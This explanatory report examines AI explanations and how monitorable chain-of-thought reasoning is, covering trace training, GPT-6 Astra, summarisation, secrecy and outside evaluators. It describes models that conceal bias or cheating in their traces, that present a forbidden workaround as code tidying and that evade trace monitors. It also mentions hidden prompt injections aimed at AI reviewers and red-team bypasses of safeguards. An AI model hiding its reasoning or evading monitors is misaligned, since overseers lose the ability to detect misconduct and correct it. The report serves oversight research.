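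Agarwal and colleagues think the right balance depends on the use. They argue that doctors, lawyers and lenders need faithful explanations, while a student may be better off with a plausible one. In their example, a student asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, but the student learns more from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

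A student learning from a model's proof needs the steps to be correct, not just plausible. A plausible but invalid proof would be worse than none, because the student might learn the mistake. People in the same profession can also need different kinds of explanation. A doctor who asks a model how a drug works needs correct pharmacology, but one who asks why it rated a patient as high-risk needs to know what affected the rating.

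*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) tested whether the two aims conflict in practice. Two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, classified the sentiment of film reviews, the intent of requests and the topic of news posts. Six attribution methods ranked the words in each text by importance. Lu and Ma measured faithfulness by removing or keeping the top-ranked words, and plausibility by comparing the rankings with GPT-4's.

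The methods based on Shapley values and LIME were generally the most faithful, and more than 60% of their top four words for reviews and requests matched GPT-4's choices. On news topics, removing the words that the Shapley method ranked highest lowered BERT's confidence by 0.89, compared with 0.13 for the weakest method. Removing GPT-4's choices lowered it by 0.58, although GPT-4 chose those words by their meaning. Lu and Ma conclude that developers can aim for explanations that are both convincing and faithful.

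The evidence for this is thin. The reviews and requests averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by roughly half. The full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. GPT-4 also served as the judge in place of humans, after its judgments were compared with one researcher's on some of the texts.

The three tasks also make agreement likely. A good model should call a review positive because of the word "enjoy", and a person would give the same reason. The study shows that a faithful explanation can be plausible when a model relies on sensible cues, but it provides little evidence about a model that relies on an alumni network, or about paragraphs a model writes to explain itself.

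Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them. They describe self-explanations as "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". A model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. It might also put the results of a technical analysis into plain words.

They argue for their position but don't test it with an experiment. They want people to evaluate self-explanations as arguments, not treat them as accounts of what the model did. This is in tension with their claim that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and their description of actionability as a complement to faithfulness.

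The two aims conflict less when the reader's action doesn't depend on how the model reached its output. A doctor can check the evidence for a diagnosis against the patient's records, so it may not matter whether that evidence led the model to its suggestion. But the rejected candidate's database course will be largely wasted if the note is wrong about the tool, so a false explanation harms her more when it is easy to act on.

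Putting technical results into plain words is probably the best way to get an explanation that is both convincing and true to the model. A company first finds the causes of the model's output by experiment, and only then writes, or has a model write, a readable account of them. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may omit or invent causes when it writes the account, and recommend using fixed formats and checking the account against the original results. A person can do this check easily if the results are a short list of factors and scores.

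### Which uses can tolerate an unfaithful explanation?

An unfaithful explanation can be good enough when the reader needs a fact about the subject and can check it. The explanation has to be correct, but it doesn't have to describe how the model reached its answer. A student can follow a correct proof whether or not the model found the answer that way. An editor can use a model's arguments for cutting a paragraph if they make sense to the editor.

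Developers, auditors and people contesting a decision need a faithful explanation because their next step depends on a fact about the model. An incomplete explanation also fails them if it leaves out a factor that changed the result.

Some uses are mixed. The recruiter can check the note about databases against the résumé and use it to justify a decision about the candidate. But if the recruiter concludes from the note that the tool ranks people by experience, and therefore trusts the other 199 scores, they are relying on an untested claim about the model.

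In a classroom, a proof that 5! is 120 is enough for a student, but a teacher who wants to know whether the model can handle harder problems needs to know whether it multiplied the numbers or recalled the result. A tutoring tool could reduce the confusion by presenting its working as a proof the student can check, rather than as a record of how it found the answer. That description would be true even if the model had memorised 120.

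## Can the same written reasoning serve users and safety monitors?

A tutoring tool can label its working as just a proof, but a reasoning trace is harder to relabel because several groups want to use the same text for different purposes. The hiring tool's trace for the rejected candidate might include this passage: "Eighteen-month gap, probably a baby. Take points off, but the note should mention databases."

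The passage would appal the recruiter, who wanted two polite lines about the candidate's experience. The developer pays for every token and wants the right score using as few as possible. A safety monitor needs the passage because it reveals both the prejudice and the plan to hide it.

Suppose the company trains the model to write nicer traces, and the passage disappears. The training rewarded the model for leaving out those words, so it may still deduct the points. Penalising the content of a trace can lead a model to conceal a behaviour instead of stopping it. The new trace would be easier for the recruiter to read but less informative for the monitor.

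Training a model to use fewer tokens can have a similar effect. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each token reduces the reward by 0.0001, a model gains 0.05 by cutting 500 tokens. It loses least by cutting tokens that don't affect the answer, such as a remark about what the note should mention. But a trace that nobody has shortened or tidied may ramble, switch languages or contain insults, so leaving it alone to help the monitor makes it worse for the recruiter.

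### Why a trace can reveal misconduct

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces were worth protecting. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and earns a reward when its final answer is right. If the reward does not depend on the trace, the researchers argued, the model can write things there that training would penalise in an answer, including an intention to misbehave.

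A model may write its reasoning down because it needs to or merely because it tends to. The need comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes through the layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a long enough series of steps that depend on each other has to pass through the written reasoning. Models also learn from human writing, and by default they use words in their reasoning much as people do.

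On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and training can change that tendency more easily than a need. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work, to require planning and therefore written reasoning. Marking someone down for an employment gap takes almost no reasoning, so a monitor checking for that fault would have to rely on the model's tendency to write its reasoning out.

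### How training changes the trace

A developer might train a model's reasoning traces directly, rewarding them for being short, following a certain style or avoiding offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might make the traces a less faithful record of how the model decides. But they don't want to rule it out, because supervising the reasoning might also make the model reason more safely. They suggest that a dramatic gain in safety could justify a small loss of monitorability.

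Companies that try to avoid direct pressure have sometimes applied it by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that automated graders in some of its training runs had read traces and used them in scores that affected the reward. OpenAI argued that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.)

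Redwood, a safety research organisation, criticised Anthropic more harshly in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic had reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces. A company can therefore break a policy against grading traces without knowing it, so the policy needs engineering checks.

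Indirect pressure on the trace is harder to avoid because it comes from training on the answers. The same weights produce both, so training a model to give agreeable answers may also make its traces more agreeable. If the people who rate answers can see the traces, their opinion of a trace may also influence the rating.

Acting on what a monitor finds can make later models' traces less revealing, even if developers never score a trace. Suppose traces reveal that a model cheats on 30 of 1,000 training tasks, and the developers repair those 30. Any tasks on which the model cheated without mentioning it stay in the set, and the next model can still earn rewards by cheating on them. Over several generations, this may favour cheating that leaves no sign in the trace.

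Researchers have built models that carry out more steps in their activations before they output a word, which reduces the need for a written trace. These models may leave their reasoning unwritten even if training never penalises them for revealing it.

### What readable reasoning has cost

The Chinese company DeepSeek found in a comparison that rewarding its R1 model, released in January 2025, for keeping its written reasoning in one language slightly lowered the model's performance. The model had mixed languages in its reasoning during reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek supplemented the reward for accuracy with one equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. If that language was English, a trace with 900 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.9. DeepSeek kept the language reward because people found the traces more readable.

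This puts direct pressure on the trace's language, but not on what the trace reveals. It probably helps monitors as well as users, although Emmons and colleagues later found that R1 still sometimes switched to Chinese.

OpenAI found a larger effect on readers in a 2024 study of solutions to school mathematics problems. After a model was trained only to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking its solutions. OpenAI then trained the model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, while training the smaller model to recognise wrong ones. People became better at checking the model's solutions, but its accuracy improved less than when it was trained only to get the right answer.

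The researchers also trained the model in a second role, in which it wrote wrong solutions intended to pass the check. People became worse at judging these solutions as training went on. Readable working helped people when the model was trained to be correct, but a model trained to mislead could use the same skill. The study concerned solutions written for a reader, so its findings apply more to what users see than to a trace meant for a monitor.

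Making a model easier to monitor can also make it more expensive to run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". For example, suppose a large model needs 1,000 tokens for a task and a smaller one needs 6,000 at a quarter of the price per token. The company would pay 50% more to use the smaller model. Unlike DeepSeek's language reward, this approach does not change how the reasoning trace is trained.

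A more recent proposal is to train traces to be informative without asking a monitor to score them. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about that output:

information = H(output) − H(output | trace)

Here H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If four answers are equally likely before anyone reads the trace, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the trace makes one answer 90% likely and the others equally unlikely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.63 bits, a reduction of about 1.37 bits.

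Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. On models whose traces had not become less monitorable, it made monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses. These results suggest that some direct training could help monitors. But a trace can predict an output without explaining it. A trace that ends with "score: 41" predicts the candidate's score perfectly even if it never mentions her employment gap, so the measure would have to be combined with tests of what a trace leaves out.

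### Showing users a summary instead

One way to reduce the conflict is to hide the trace from users. OpenAI did this in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a model-written summary instead. It argued that a company could monitor a hidden trace for signs that the model was manipulating someone, but only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the trace to follow its content policies or please users, and it did not want to show users a trace without such training.

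OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons. Competitive advantage has little to do with monitoring but a great deal to do with model copying. OpenAI acknowledged the policy's disadvantages and said it had tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

By the middle of 2025, Google was also showing "thought summaries" for its Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic had begun to summarise the longer traces of its Claude 4 models, although it had shown Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in full. DeepSeek displayed R1's whole trace. A company that publishes a model's weights can't limit people to a summary anyway, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes.

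Korbak and colleagues consider the opposite policy, in which companies show users the trace so that they can report problems. They don't recommend for or against it, but they think it could backfire. A company that publishes every trace has legal and reputational reasons to make the traces look safe, and may start training them directly. If a screenshot of the passage about the baby reached the newspapers, for example, the quickest remedy would be to train the model not to write such things.

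A summary protects the trace from this pressure but deprives users and outside researchers of evidence. The recruiter who reads "I compared the candidate's experience with the job requirements" can't tell whether the summariser left out the baby. Even an accurate summary would omit whatever the trace omitted. In Young's hint tests, references to the hint appeared far more often in the traces than in the answers, a comparison he could make because he had the traces. A researcher who had only summaries and found no reference to a hint wouldn't know whether the model or the summariser had left it out.

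Users may lose less than researchers when they see a summary instead of the full trace. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people judged answers only slightly better with the full trace than with a summary, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Most users would also rather read a paragraph than several thousand tokens. But a summary can't replace the full trace for a researcher who wants to know whether a company's claims about monitoring are true.

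Companies have begun to give outsiders some other evidence. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, though some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Other developers can use this material on their own models, but outsiders who can't see OpenAI's traces can't reproduce the results that depend on those traces.

Some outsiders now have closer access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Their tasks include assessing whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developer's safeguards.

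OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Still, a specialist with partial access to the traces and training data can test much more than a member of the public with a summary.

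### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

Hiding reasoning traces from users hasn't been enough to keep the traces informative. At the end of 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not seem to degrade monitorability much on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their traces got shorter during training and monitorability fell. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models still struggled to control what they wrote in their traces. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its trace probably can't use it to mislead a monitor.

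On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning trace and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra works on a task and another model, acting as the monitor, then has to judge its conduct, for example whether it cheated or let a hint influence its answer. The monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that it catches by the share of cases without the behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none.

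At most trace lengths, monitors did worse when they saw only Astra's trace than when they saw only Sol's. Much of the gap came from shorter traces that left out the evidence, and some of Astra's traces were empty or nearly empty. In three kinds of task, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. It did not close on some health questions, where information OpenAI had added to the task shifted Astra's answers but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of it. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code tidying, whereas Sol more openly called it a way round the rule. OpenAI notes that this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment.

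Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better. Some of that improvement came from faults in the tests, and some from one task on which Astra hid its misconduct less skilfully. But on some of those same health questions, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. Astra was therefore more open than Sol with the user and less open in its trace, so it is hard to treat the two texts as better and worse versions of one explanation.

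OpenAI measured control by asking models to solve problems while obeying an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between capital and small letters. The table gives results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. OpenAI compared traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control.

| Model | Traces that obeyed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
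| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

A user who wants tidy reasoning might like a model that follows instructions about how to write it, but the same skill makes the reasoning trace less trustworthy for a monitor. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor would read its trace could make the trace disproportionately short, which occasionally let Astra evade a monitor that saw only the trace.

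Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. More of the misconduct that once required written reasoning may therefore now be possible without it.

Many of the most worrying of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if it is harder to monitor, part of the difference could reflect missed cases.

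OpenAI hasn't identified the cause. It is "fairly confident" that grading traces directly created no significant pressure, but that doesn't rule out that a grader saw some. During reinforcement learning, Astra gained more control over its trace as it became better able to work without one. If OpenAI is right about the grading, its ban on direct pressure did not prevent the decline.

According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more steps before each word. The safety experts it quotes worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the architecture changes don't explain Astra's greater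 control over its reasoning trace.

By November, OpenAI expected the decline to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without a trace, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that in about a year trace monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job.

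### Separate channels for users and monitors

The hiring tool's provider could still do better by giving monitors and recruiters different texts. The model could write its trace without anyone scoring it, and a monitor could read the trace in full. A second model could write the recruiter's summary. The provider would use people's ratings of the summaries to train only the second model, so a preference for politeness would not affect the trace by that route. An auditor could later compare a sample of summaries with their traces and count how often the summaries left out something important.

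This is probably the best available arrangement, and it would remove the most obvious reason to clean up a trace. Some indirect pressure would remain, because the first model still has to produce answers that people like, and it uses the same weights to produce the trace. The arrangement also doesn't help when the trace is empty. A provider can check a summary against the trace, but the recruiter has to trust the provider about the result.

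A monitor can use evidence other than a model's words. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers read a model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Activations exist even when the reasoning trace is blank, but a classifier can detect only what its developers trained it to detect, while reading a trace can reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

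OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This lets it notice a decline while it can still respond, perhaps by going back to an earlier version of the model, as Korbak and colleagues suggested. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation in monitorability beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations.

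A company that kept such a limit alone would be at a disadvantage, since a competitor could use the cheaper or more capable design. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Fortune, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Pachocki later argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

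Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a proposal for developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until their ability to monitor models reaches a stated milestone, such as a successor to trace monitors. Perplexity is easier to measure than monitorability, and OpenAI's research links it to reasoning without a trace. But two models that predict text equally well could differ a great deal in how much their traces reveal, so a limit based on perplexity alone would apply equally to developers that keep their traces informative and those that don't.

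## When do secrecy and security justify withholding an explanation?

OpenAI gave o1's users summaries instead of reasoning traces partly for competitive advantage. Companies also withhold information to stop others from copying a model, to keep people from adapting their inputs to a known rule, and to protect private data and safeguards. These are all good reasons to keep some things secret. For example, the company that made the language model inside the hiring tool can reasonably refuse to publish its weights, but that doesn't justify hiding from the candidate that the gap in her employment lowered her score by 17 points.

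### Commercial secrets

A provider may spend years finding out which data, training methods and designs work. If it had to publish its findings, competitors could use them without paying for the failed experiments, and the provider would have less reason to do the research. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company keeps some information private because it is commercially sensitive, including information about computing power and training.

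The company usually decides what counts as a secret, and that can include evidence about risk. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

An outsider who is allowed to read the withheld passages can at least check the developer's reasons for withholding them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic had removed five passages and gave intellectual property as the reason for four of them. METR (2026) thought the stated reasons were appropriate overall, but noted that one passage was commercially sensitive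 and contained no intellectual property. METR also considered whether the cuts were reasonable given society's interest in transparency, and whether any of them affected its disagreements with the report.

Reviewers who check a report's redactions can still miss evidence that the company left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a report that relied on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

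Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for refusing to explain a single decision. A competitor who reads that an employment gap lowers a score by 17 points can't copy the tool from that alone. In the Austrian credit case, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled out a blanket refusal on these grounds.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities by sending it many prompts and training another model to reproduce the answers. This is called distillation, and reasoning traces are especially useful for it because they include the steps as well as the result. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1, by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with it. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

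In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished. These are Anthropic's own figures about its competitors, but they show why a provider might not want to display full reasoning traces to millions of users.

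They also show that hiding the trace is only a partial defence, since someone copying the model can ask it to explain itself. Limits on how much each customer can request and checks on who opens accounts address the problem more directly.

Copying a model on this scale takes far more text than explaining decisions to the people they affect. A hiring company that sent letters to 10,000 rejected applicants a year would take 1,600 years to send 16 million. A competitor that trained a model on those letters would also gain very little beyond the ability to write about résumés.

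### Adapting to a disclosed rule

Suppose a bank blocks any payment of more than €900 to a new account at night. If it publishes that rule, thieves will send €890 at noon. Secrecy is most useful when, as here, people can easily change the input without changing what the rule is meant to detect.

People also try to influence AI systems whose rules nobody has disclosed. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to write positive reviews. The researchers didn't need to know how any particular reviewing tool worked, and neither do applicants who hide instructions in their résumés, so keeping the scoring rule secret does little to stop either group.

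Disclosing a rule can even be useful when people respond by improving the quality it is meant to measure. An applicant who learns that database experience counts, and then gets some, becomes a better candidate. Disclosing a penalty for résumé gaps may instead lead applicants to change their dates, which doesn't make them better candidates. But if gaps don't predict job performance, the company should probably drop the penalty rather than keep it secret.

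Secrecy also favours applicants who can pay someone to test 50 versions of a résumé on a similar tool. A company can reduce the risk of gaming by naming the main factors after a decision without publishing exact weights or thresholds beforehand. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give their main reasons for refusing credit, and they still use credit scores.

### Private data and details of safeguards

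Some explanations would expose other people's information. The recruiter might be able to explain the candidate's rank most clearly by showing her the ten applications that ranked higher, but those applicants didn't agree to that. The same applies to personal records in a model's training data. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold other people's records, but a weak one for withholding facts about the candidate's own file, such as the result of the test that removed her employment gap, which used nobody else's data.

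A precise explanation of how a safeguard fails can also show people how to defeat it. In an October 2026 update, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI would have good reason to keep the details private at least until it had fixed those vulnerabilities.

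But secrecy can also hide a fix that doesn't work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. When a company can't safely publish the details of a fix, someone outside the company needs to be able to check them.

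### What a deployer can explain without the model

The hiring company may owe the candidate an explanation even though another company holds the model's weights, training records and perhaps the full reasoning trace. The hiring company can still learn a good deal by sending text to the model through its interface and reading the responses.

| What the company wants to know | Can it find out through the interface? |
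|---|---|
| Which facts in her application changed the score? | Yes, by changing each fact and running the tool again |
| Do other applicants with gaps lose points? | Yes, by running the same test on their applications |
| Is the model's stated reason true? | In part, by testing the factor it names |
| What did the model write before giving the score? | Only if the provider supplies the trace, since a summary may omit something |
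| Does the effect of her college reflect race? | Only indirectly, by comparing many colleges, because it can't examine the activations |
| Why did training produce the penalty? | No |
| Is this the same model that scored her? | Only if the provider identifies its versions and keeps old ones available |

Testing through the interface takes many more runs when factors act together. If ten facts might matter, changing each one alone requires 11 versions of the application, including the original, or 220 runs at 20 runs per version. Testing every combination requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions and 20,480 runs. The provider might also mistake thousands of nearly identical prompts from one account for an attempt to copy its model, so it would help if the hiring company arranged the tests with the provider in advance.

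The provider could help without revealing its secrets. It could remove the direction that tracks race from the model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did. It could then score the application again and return only the new score. The hiring company would learn whether race had mattered, although it would have to trust the provider to run the test properly.

EU law gives the hiring company little help in getting this. The model's provider must inform "downstream providers", a term the European Commission uses in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Here the downstream provider is the firm that built the screening tool. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission has opened a channel for such firms to report suspected violations by a model's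 provider. The hiring company only uses the screening tool, so it would probably have to rely on the general complaints tool or on its contract.

The contract is the more promising route. The company could require the supplier to keep old versions, release the trace when somebody disputes a decision, and run internal tests on request. A large employer might get these terms, but a small one probably couldn't.

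### Who can check what a company says?

Companies can release different information to different people. The table compares four levels of access.

| Level of access | Who can check the company's claims | Who is left out | Why the company might still conceal something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone, but only by testing the product or comparing public facts | Everyone, for claims about what happens inside the company | Bad news can lose customers and invite lawsuits |
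| Information for deployers | Firms that use or build on the model, by testing it | Affected people and the public | An honest list of faults can lose a sale |
| Confidential report to an authority | Officials, if they have the expertise and can demand more | Affected people, deployers and outside researchers | A bad report can lead to a fine |
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators, within the scope they have agreed | Everyone who sees only their published findings | The company chooses the evaluators, may pay them and can request redactions |

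Public summaries of training data can be vague. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that OpenAI lists broad sources for its o3 and o4-mini models, such as public internet content and information from partners and users, but does not make clear exactly how it acquired the data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites a fuller account for Claude 4, which includes paid contractors and a web crawler that follows websites' standard instructions. A reader could not use either account to identify which texts had taught a model to penalise employment gaps.

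An authority can ask a provider for much more than the public can. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authority to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data it strictly needs. These protections give the provider less reason to refuse, but they also mean the public may never see the evidence behind the authority's conclusion.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them by then. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations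 and monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and the summaries of training content that they had failed to publish.

Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that on 1 September the Commission still would not name the companies it had asked for information. The requests show that the AI Office is using its powers, but not whether it received useful answers. The July amendments also allow the Office to carry out on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. However, a job candidate with a complaint about a hiring tool built on another company's model would normally have to go to a national authority, which may not have the information the AI Office has gathered about the model.

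Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. The law its governor signed on 6 July 2026 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. New York requires only a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

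Lawyers disagree about whether Illinois officials will get the full audit reports. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they will, while the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes the reports that go to officials as summarised and redacted too. If Hunton is right, the state will be less able to judge whether a redaction hides something important.

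TechNet, an industry group, objected that without national standards, auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The worry is reasonable, and auditors paid by the developer may be tempted to decide unclear cases in its favour.

### What evaluators were promised and what they got

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

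Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what. Such precautions reduce the risk, but every additional organisation that holds a secret is another place someone could steal it from.

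Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR the promised access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

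Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against combining evaluation with other significant business of this kind.

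On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews alone don't show what the new access has added, because METR was already doing similar reviews. In a 2025 pilot, it had seen an unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had interviewed key employees (METR, 2025).

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November grant less than Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. The terms vary widely, as thezvi explains. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.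 Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, which is a useful protection but does not help if the employee never speaks. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and can speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others.

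Employees may also be reluctant to speak because they could lose their jobs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account.

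More access can also produce more evidence than a small team can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recalls the earlier investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face. Three outside researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

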